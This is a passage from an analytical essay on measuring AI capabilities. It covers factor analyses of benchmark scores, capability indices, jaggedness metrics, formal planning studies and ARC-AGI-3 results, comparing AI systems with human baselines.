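Zhu recounts the earlier findings. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a strong general factor among 591 models. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks, which they gave names such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Kearns's data supported five factors, or six after the correction for size.

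These counts conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers used different rules to decide how many dimensions to count. In the table of five models, the three eigenvalues are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Kaiser's rule keeps one component, while explaining at least 85% of the variance takes two and explaining at least 95% takes all three. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with an 85% threshold, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Even within Zhu's data, parallel analysis gave one factor, while a criterion that balances improvement in fit against a penalty for complexity gave four.

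The number of models makes a difference too. For a random table with n models and p tests, the largest eigenvalue is roughly

(1 + √(p/n))²

With 96 models and 12 tests, the largest eigenvalue expected from noise alone is 1.83, close to the 1.79 that Zhu obtained by simulation. With Kearns's 4,395 models and 19 tests, it is only 1.14, so a modest second dimension that would be hidden by noise in the smaller study could easily exceed the threshold in the larger one. However, Kearns's models represent only 64 basic designs, and quirks of a widely copied design could show up as a factor.

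Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their factors were uncorrelated. If abilities are in fact correlated, this assumption spreads what they have in common over several factors, so no single factor looks general. Zhu allowed factors to correlate, and two of the three pairs correlated strongly, at 0.67 and 0.72. A researcher could describe such scores as three abilities or as a single ability with three branches.

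Perhaps the most important reason is the choice of tests. A factor is what several tests share, so an ability can have its own factor only if at least two tests measure it, and preferably more. If a set of benchmarks contains only one planning test, whatever is special about planning ends up in e, which combines what is specific to that test with measurement error. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include no formal planning test. Finding one factor among them is therefore good evidence about the abilities they cover, but little evidence about whether planning is separate.

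### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Some researchers assume that scores move along a single dimension and use it to compare models. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. An ordinary average wouldn't work, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and researchers rarely run old models on new benchmarks.

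Epoch AI gets around this by linking benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Suppose a 2024 model scores 90% on an old test and 30% on a new one, which is evidently harder. If a 2026 model scores 60% on the new test and a 2022 model scores 50% on the old one, the 2024 model ranks between them. The 2026 model is therefore better than the 2022 model, even though the two have no test in common.

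A standard formula for scales of this kind comes from item response theory, a branch of the study of human tests:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the scores at once. Kearns uses a similar formula with an extra term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

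The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every α by ten. A model at 150 is therefore not 50% more capable than one at 100, and a ten-point gap is meaningful only in comparison with other gaps on the same scale.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that, as long as every α is positive, a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark. If model A beats model B at chemistry but loses to it at planning, no choice of C can fit both results, so the index treats at least one as a deviation. Such deviations are fairly small in practice, and Epoch AI reports that the scores the index predicts match the actual ones very well. The index's median correlation with the individual benchmarks is 0.90, but a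 high correlation is expected because the index is built from those benchmarks. Its correlation with one of them was only 0.46.

The index can fit a model's scores well even if the model is much better at some kinds of task than others. Suppose a model has C = 2, a knowledge benchmark has D = 0, a planning benchmark has D = 5, and both α's are 1. The index predicts scores of 88% on knowledge and 5% on planning, so if the model gets those scores, the fit is perfect. The formula accounts for the low planning score by giving that benchmark a high D, and D would be just as high if the benchmark consisted of errands that any adult could plan but every model planned badly.

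If the formula continues to hold, planning will catch up as general capability grows. Once C reaches 5, the expected scores are 99% on knowledge and 50% on planning. People who believe in a general ability expect this kind of gap to be temporary. But the formula only describes how scores have moved together so far, and the pattern could change if laboratories shifted their priorities.

### Perfect correlation and poor planning

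The simplest example of the problem needs only three models and two tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 60 | 5 |
| Middle | 75 | 10 |
| Late | 90 | 15 |

For every 15 points higher a model scores on knowledge, it scores 5 points higher on planning. The correlation is therefore exactly 1, and a single dimension explains all the variance. Yet the best model fails at 85% of the planning tasks. If this pattern holds, a model with a perfect knowledge score will still score only about 18% on planning.

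Now suppose the planning scores were 85, 90 and 95. The correlation would still be 1, and the component analysis would give the same result, because it first subtracts each test's average. That step also removed the models' weakness at code in the earlier table. The analysis therefore can't show whether a set of models can plan.

Someone who looked only at the correlation might also make the reverse mistake, concluding that two abilities conflict when the models are excellent at both. For example, three models that score 95, 96 and 97 on knowledge and 97, 95 and 96 on planning have a correlation of −0.5 between the two tests.

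A strong correlation does make some kinds of unevenness unlikely, as it does with the two parts of the SAT. Zhu's benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average. If knowledge and planning correlated that strongly among models, and the scores followed a bell curve, a model two standard deviations above the others' average in knowledge would have only about a one in 200 chance of being below their average in planning. With a correlation of 0.48, the figure Kearns found after allowing for size, the chance would be about one in seven. So a model that scores far above others in knowledge is unlikely to score far below them in planning, provided the two correlate about as strongly as the abilities in these studies.

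However, the average in that calculation is for AI models, all of which could be worse at planning than an ordinary adult. Finding out whether 15% on a planning test is a poor result requires giving people the same test.

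## What changes when people are put on the same scale

Ordinary adults solve about 77% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, highly skilled people from other fields score 22%, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Many AI models instead do well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

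A single index can't show that an average adult beats a model at puzzles but loses to it at science. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a higher number should mean a better score on every benchmark, so whichever of the two ranks higher should win at both. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem when it added human results to the index. Its one-axis version avoids it by leaving out eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI.

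### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the lab published a version in which every test-taker, human or machine, has four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

The θ's are the test-taker's abilities. The λ's are the benchmark's loadings, which are never negative and determine how much each ability counts. The difficulty d is the level the weighted abilities have to reach, and g is the guessing floor, which is 0.25 for questions with four options.

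Suppose there are only two abilities, puzzles and science. An adult's ability is 2 in puzzles and −1 in science, and a model's is 0 in puzzles and 3 in science. On a puzzle benchmark with a loading of 1.5 on puzzles, a difficulty of 1 and no guessing, the adult scores 88% and the model 27%. On a four-option science test with a loading of 1 on science and a difficulty of 1.5, the adult scores 31% and the model 86%. Two abilities are enough for the adult to lead on one test and the model on the other, which a single ability can't produce.

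Because the formula adds the weighted abilities together, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Suppose a benchmark gives both abilities a weight of 1, with a difficulty of 2 and no guessing. The lopsided model, with abilities of 0 and 3, and a balanced one, with 1.5 and 1.5, both score 73%. If the benchmark instead requires both abilities at once, each ability has its own curve, and the expected score is the product of the two curves. With a difficulty of 1 on each, the lopsided model drops to 24% and the balanced one to 39%.

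The lab also tried the second kind of formula, but the calculation never reached a stable answer. A mixture of the two formulas reached one only under heavy constraints, and its predictions were worse. These results are only weak evidence against bottlenecks, because the data are average scores on whole benchmarks, which don't show which questions a system failed or why.

### The best models and nine kinds of people

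The lab included nine tiers of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most exclusively on it.

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, all abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, about level with skilled generalists, below experts |
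| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath and WMDP, which covers hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index and GBAEval, all made up of long tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | Below people, but only because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

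If recent trends continue, the lab expects the best models to match domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and to outperform committees of experts on agentic capabilities by mid-2027.

The extra axes clearly improve prediction. The lab used a logarithmic measure to estimate how well each version would predict scores left out of the calculation. The four-axis version scored about 1,000 points higher than the single index, with a standard error of 33, and 191 points higher than a three-axis version. But the comparison includes the human results, so it doesn't show how much four axes would help with AI models alone.

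People's positions on these axes are much less certain. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, many sets of abilities and loadings fit equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. The lab made the runs agree by adding two assumptions. One is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The other is that a new model is probably better than its predecessor in the same family.

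The first assumption strongly affects the puzzle axis. None of the domain-expert scores the lab collected comes from an abstract puzzle test, so experts' apparent lead there rests mostly on assuming that someone with a chemistry PhD is no worse at puzzles than other well-educated people. The agentic axis has a similar weakness because the lab has no human results for any of the three benchmarks that define it. The second assumption pushes successive models upwards, which is the pattern that people who believe in a general ability would expect, so the upward trends are not fully independent evidence for their view.

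Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently while fitting the scores just as well. In those four runs, the best models are still below average adults on fluid intelligence but will soon pass every human tier on agentic capabilities. The human tiers hardly moved on the science axis. The data therefore support AI's lead on science tests but don't settle whether AI is better or worse than an average adult at abstract puzzles.

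### Whether AI already knows more than any human

The lead on the science axis comes from results like these, in which the specialists have or are working towards a PhD in the subject:

| Benchmark | Specialists | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81% | 95% |
| WMDP, biology | 61% | 88% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 43% | 81% |

The gap is widest in chemistry, but 43% is an average over a broad test, and a higher total doesn't show who knows a specialty best. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of the questions are in a chemist's own specialty, and she gets 95% of those right and 30% of the rest. Her total is 43%. A model that gets 81% in every specialty beats her overall but does worse than she does in hers.

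The GPQA result is also less decisive than it looks. The test's makers chose the Diamond questions from a larger set, favouring those that specialists had answered correctly and most other people had not. In the larger set, specialists scored lower (67% in biology and 72% in chemistry) and people from other fields scored higher (43% and 31%). The specialists were also ordinary members of their profession, and nobody has given these tests to the best chemist in the world.

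Humanity's Last Exam is a harder collection of questions, contributed by specialists from many fields. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed both the original exam and GPQA Diamond as legacy tests, and the company's main index used a newer version called HLE-Diamond. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has no human score for the exam. Even a perfect score would not settle whether an AI knows more than specialists do in their own fields. A system with that score would know more than any one contributor, but it would only have matched each of them on their own questions, since whoever wrote a question presumably knew the answer.

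So it is reasonable to believe that AI knows more in total than any human, but these tests don't show that it has surpassed the best specialists in their own fields. Knowledge also includes recognising what one doesn't know. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 its test of factual knowledge. The model had the highest accuracy recorded on the test up to then, but was worse than other leading models at avoiding made-up answers.

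Doing science requires more than recall, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab says the benchmarks on its science axis mostly reward breadth of recall across a field. CritPt is closer to research. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 problems, which resemble the warm-up projects a supervisor might give a new graduate student. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that the best model, GPT-5.2, had scored only 11.5%, although models had already overtaken specialists on GPQA-type questions.

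That gap has probably narrowed a great deal. By October, Artificial Analysis had also retired the original CritPt and was using the hardest problems from a second version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Such progress is a contribution to mathematics rather than a feat of memory. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who has an obvious interest in saying so, claimed that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi agreed that the model solves extremely hard problems but complained that it has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but it roughly matches the lopsidedness in question.

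### A profile of ten abilities

The four axes came from whichever benchmarks had scores. Hendrycks and colleagues instead started with a list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by analysing how people's results on many kinds of mental test correlate. The list has ten broad abilities, each containing narrower ones that are measured with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people.

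On this profile, GPT-5 got the full mark for planning, on tasks such as arranging a 14-day trip to three cities when only some of them have direct flights between them. But planning is worth only one point out of 100. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback, and zero for avoiding made-up facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. For example, a model that can't store memories may still appear to remember a project because its developers put the whole record into its input each time. This takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it stops working for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. So a full mark for planning a trip is weak evidence that a model can handle a month-long project.

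*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds two objections. The first is that the profile covers many subjects but doesn't require a system to cope with new conditions, which is a different kind of generality. The second is that the profile leaves out acting independently, and the definition doesn't specify whether a system that does well only when prompted would qualify.

The total is a plain average, so a strength in one ability cancels out a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated it with a family of averages that penalise unevenness:

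M_p = ((1/n) · Σ s_iᵖ)^(1/p)

Here the s's are the scores for the n abilities. With p = 1 this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest one counts. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Fourati then averaged the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 fell from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (The 58% is a point above the total that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

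The 24% depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny positive number. He reports a geometric mean of 16%, which matches a replacement of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. A replacement of one hundredth would give 39%. The general point is more reliable than the exact figure. If the weakest ability does limit the whole, improving it helps far more than a plain average suggests. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30% would lift the plain average by only three points, but it would lift the geometric mean from 16% to 55%.

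In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue that ordinary research and engineering will close most of the remaining gaps. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimates a 50% chance that AI will reach a total of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. An AI could still score 95 while failing completely at planning, which is worth only one point.

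### A number for jaggedness

A profile shows where a system is weak, but it doesn't give a single figure for how uneven the system is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose one. The first step is to express each result by how far it lies from the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

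They suggest cutting off z at limits such as +3 and −3, so that one enormous lead doesn't swamp everything else. The resulting list of z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of that list:

J = √((1/N) · Σ (z_i − z̄)²)

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks. On a 2025 mathematics competition with 15 problems, people averaged 6.24 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2. On ARC-AGI, people averaged 64.2% in the study Morris and colleagues used, and the model scored 41%.

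| | Mathematics z | Puzzles z | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model improved on both tasks and became less jagged, because its puzzle score rose more than its mathematics score. This is slight evidence that a weak ability can catch up quickly. But two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration. The two comparison groups also differ. The competitors are unusually good at mathematics, so against ordinary adults the model's mathematics z-score would be higher and the model more jagged, unless the cut-off prevented this.

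J alone doesn't identify lopsided systems. A model with z-scores of +1 and −1 has a J of 1, and so does a model with +3 and +1, although only the first is worse than people at anything. The cut-off at 3 also gives the same score to a model slightly better than nearly everyone at chemistry and one far beyond the best chemist. Finding a lopsided system requires the highest and lowest z-scores as well as the spread.

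Morris and colleagues also discuss whether the profile should list mental abilities, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the tasks people use AI for. Mental abilities make a short list, but nobody has shown that a high score on one predicts how well a model does at real work. Practical skills are easier for users to interpret, but there are thousands of them. J remains a proposal until someone settles on a list and measures it. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but say a sufficiently advanced system might learn to remove its own weaknesses.

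### Rating the tasks

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, later published in Nature), by José Hernández-Orallo and many co-authors, presents another method, ADeLe, which rates the questions before the test-takers. It defines 18 scales, such as attention, logical reasoning, social understanding and knowledge of the natural sciences, and describes each level. On the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate education. A language model then rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human ones.

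A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that don't demand more on any other scale. This score doesn't change when other systems join the comparison, which is an advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index. It can also measure an ability that every model has or every model lacks, which the ADeLe Team note factor analysis can't detect. Finding only one to three factors is consistent with jaggedness, contrary to what the team argue, because even perfectly correlated scores can be very uneven, as the earlier example of three models showed.

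The ratings also show that a benchmark's name reveals little about what it measures. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team listed the abilities that each was supposed to measure and those that it did measure. The two lists had nothing in common for nine of the benchmarks, including one called Reasoning, and never overlapped by more than 40%.

Comparing a system's abilities with the demands of a question predicts fairly well whether the system will succeed. When given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, both from tasks the prediction method hadn't seen, the method assigns the first a higher chance of success 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the 15 models tested, this figure ranges from 73% to 85%, with GPT-4o the highest.

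In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's analysis of 21 models, the trend has passed level 5 on every group of scales, with no sign of a plateau. This is some evidence against a permanent weakness, but it has large gaps:

- No question is harder than level 5, so the highest scores are extrapolations.
- All the questions are text, the models had no tools, and the analysis includes no Claude models.
- None of the 18 scales is for planning.

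The method can also make a model's abilities look more even than they are. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in chemistry, and a model has level 6 in mathematics but only level 1 in chemistry. The model will probably fail because its chemistry is too weak, but the failure will lower its mathematics score and leave its chemistry score unchanged, because mathematics is the larger demand.

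### Uneven by whose standard

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept", because a model counts as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. A model with exactly the human pattern would have a J of zero. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were the standard instead, people would count as jagged, because they are better at puzzles than their mathematical ability would suggest.

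The online post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* shows how hard it is to judge a machine's errors by human expectations. Its author asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words, got 401, and took this as a sign that people and AI can't be placed on a single scale. A reader replied that people couldn't improvise a speech of exactly 269 words without counting either. The task is also harder for language models than it looks, because they process text in chunks that don't always match words. Another reader reported that OpenAI's o3 model, released the day after the post, got the word count right.

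The objection shows that there is no neutral fact about how jagged a system is overall. Even ADeLe's scales, which need no human test results, use human schooling to define some of their levels. But whether a system can do a particular task doesn't depend on what anyone expected. A plan that gets a family to the airport after their flight has left has failed, no matter how hard planning is for people. The objection also doesn't refute the claim that an AI could know more than any human but plan worse than an ordinary adult, because that claim is explicitly a comparison with people.

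Users still can't tell where a model will make errors, a practical problem that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes. Kelly and colleagues measured how uneven results can be across similar requests, using groups of four closely related, easy questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single questions right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole group and repeated attempts. Someone who relies on a model for such questions has to check its answers, even if the model doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

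## Can models plan? Formal tasks and unfamiliar games

Formal planning is the easiest kind of planning to test. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use the example of a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. A formal version of the problem has four parts:

- The objects are a truck, a package and two cities.
- The permitted actions are loading, driving and unloading. Each has conditions (to unload a package, the truck must be carrying it) and effects (the package is then in the city where the truck is).
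- In the starting state, the truck and the package are both in Paris, and a route connects the cities.
- The goal is to have the package in London.

The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload. A checking program takes each action in order, tests whether its conditions are met and updates the facts. If the plan leaves out loading, the check fails at unloading because the truck is empty.

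Checking a plan is quick even when the plan is long, but finding one can be very hard. With three trucks, ten packages and twenty cities, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible arrangements. Conventional planning programs, called planners, search through such arrangements and use rules of thumb to decide which to try first.

### The finding that models could not plan

Between 2022 and 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues repeatedly found that language models could not solve such problems reliably. Their test set, PlanBench, includes problems about stacking up to five blocks, whose solutions take at most 16 steps. Models remained unreliable even when they were asked to reason step by step or trained on examples.

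Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) recount two explanations for these failures in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. Valmeekam's group argued that models retrieve something resembling a plan and don't track how each action changes the situation. Kambhampati's group added in 2024 that a language model could help other software plan but could not produce correct plans by itself, because it has no internal model of the world.

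In the most telling test, researchers replaced words such as "stack" and "block" with meaningless ones and left the rules as they were. This doesn't affect a conventional planner, which never uses the meaning of a name. A model that works from the rules should also manage, but one that relies on remembered text about stacking blocks can no longer use it. Early models failed almost completely, which was good evidence that they depended on familiar words. Some drop was to be expected, since people would also find a delivery harder to plan if "drive" became "qzx" and "Paris" became "k7".

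### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran a similar test on much harder problems. They created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. A domain is a set of rules, such as those for stacking blocks, and a task is one problem within it. The largest block-stacking task had 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the rules, the task, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes.

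Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of three conventional planners and the winner of one of the competition's tracks, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The last column of the table shows the results when random strings replaced all the names.

| Domain | What the planner has to do | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
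| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a floor in a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their targets | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 |
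| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. On the other six together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. Using the best of the three conventional planners in each domain would have solved 253 tasks, but no one could have known which planner to pick before seeing the results. The word "rival" in the study's title is therefore about right, and "surpass" would be too strong.

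Corrêa and colleagues observe that models excel where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. Rovers and Sokoban are less repetitive. In Sokoban, a wrong push can leave a box permanently stuck, so a planner that systematically tries alternatives probably has an advantage.

Gemini's failures in Miconic are more surprising. It failed nine tasks, while all three conventional planners solved every one. Any adult could work out that taking the passengers to their floors one at a time would succeed. But some tasks have hundreds of passengers and need more than a thousand actions. Gemini presumably knew what to do and made a mistake while carrying it out.

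Gemini solved 14 fewer tasks, or about 6% of its total, when the names were scrambled. The drop was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5, which went from 205 tasks to 152, and for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which went from 157 to 93. So familiar words still help the models, but the best of them depends on them much less than early models did. Gemini also generated far more intermediate reasoning when the names were meaningless.

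Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often recognised a scrambled domain from its structure, for example by working out that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four. If recognition explained its success, scrambling should have done much more harm in the domains it didn't recognise. Instead, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. This makes it unlikely that Gemini was mainly recalling solutions, though it could still have learned general methods from similar problems in training.

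GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20, all of them with the original names, and GPT-5, released four months later, solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. GPT-4.1 answered without reasoning at length first, so the increase reflects a change in the kind of model more than four months of steady improvement.

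Planning with a language model takes far more computing power than using a conventional planner. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and typically needed seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. This doesn't affect whether a model can plan, but a company with thousands of deliveries to schedule should still use a conventional planner, perhaps with a language model to translate the request.

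The study didn't test people, but very few ordinary adults could work from a list of formal facts and write out several hundred steps without a mistake. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps. The best models are almost certainly better than an ordinary adult at formal planning, so it can't be the weakness of a lopsided system built on today's technology.

### Shortest plans

A plan that drives the truck to London by way of Madrid still counts as a success in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked how close a model's plans come to the shortest possible. They gave Gemini 3 Pro block-stacking problems and designed most of them so that a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

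shortest length = 2 · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n) + 2 · (n − 1)

Here n is the number of blocks that must end up in the new tower, and each d is the number of other blocks on top of one of them at the start. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover block 3 and three cover block 16. Removing each of these takes two actions (lifting it off and putting it on the table), and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan, which Gemini found, has 2 · (7 + 3) + 2 = 22 actions.

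The problems came in four series of increasing size. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the first three series as equivalent puzzles about a network of linked points, which hid the fact that they were about towers of blocks, and Gemini solved about as many in that form. The table counts the results that they list for the block-stacking form:

| What grows | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible |
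|---|---|---|---|
| Height, number of towers and number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Height only | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

(For the last two series, the paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58%, which doesn't match these counts.)

When Gemini solved a problem in the first two series, its plan was always as short as possible. But it failed on nearly two-thirds of all the problems, often completely. One problem needed 1,614 actions, and Gemini's plan had 16.

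LAMA, a widely used conventional planner, solved only 24 of the 174 problems, but Bohnet and colleagues gave it 60 seconds for each, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, so the time limit partly explains the low score. The problems also suited Gemini. In the first three series, each tower can be dealt with separately, so a simple recipe yields a very good plan without any search. In the last series, the order of clearing the towers matters, and most of Gemini's valid plans were roughly 25% to 35% longer than necessary. LAMA, unlike Gemini, found the shortest plan with both eight and ten towers. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when a plan has to be the shortest possible.

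The results are more useful as evidence against the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues that errors grow exponentially with the length of a model's output. Gemini's longest valid plan, for one of the network puzzles, had 1,284 actions. A model that got each action right 99% of the time and never corrected itself would complete such a plan about once in 400,000 attempts, so Gemini was either far more reliable than that or caught its errors while reasoning. Bohnet and colleagues found that its reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's length, at about 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per action. This suggests that Gemini worked through the actions one after another, and it may have collapsed on the largest problems because they required more steps than it could manage.

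### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small video games, called environments, that test whether AI systems can plan when they first have to discover the rules and the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do, which object the player controls or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

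Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. Only the last step is planning in the formal sense, so a player who fails at ARC-AGI-3 may still be able to plan.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation takes h, roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an AI system needs a actions, its score on that level is

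(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

A system that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games.

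The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. An average adult may therefore well fail to finish a given game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in making its model's score look respectable, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline comes only from people who completed the level.

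### From half a percent to 62.7%

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. A system that matched the human baseline on the tutorial level of a five-level game and then got stuck would score 6.7% for that game, so Opus 4.6 was usually either failing the tutorial or wasting many moves on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved more formal planning tasks than a competition-winning planner, scored 0.4%. So in spring 2026, an AI system could be outstanding at planning with known rules and still do far worse than people in games where it had to work out the rules itself.

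The gap narrowed quickly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it in a different harness. The 62.7% is the score comparable with the earlier ones. Many reports on Astra's release compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, those two numbers come from different tests.

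All official scores come from games the public can't see. Self-reported scores close to 100% on the 25 public games mean much less, because anyone can study those games in advance. The foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### Where the planning happens

ARC Prize used two harnesses for Astra. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets a model carry forward the notes it writes, but not its private reasoning, the text it generates before each reply. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the private reasoning between moves and condense the record when it gets too long. The table shows Astra's scores with different amounts of reasoning.

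| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
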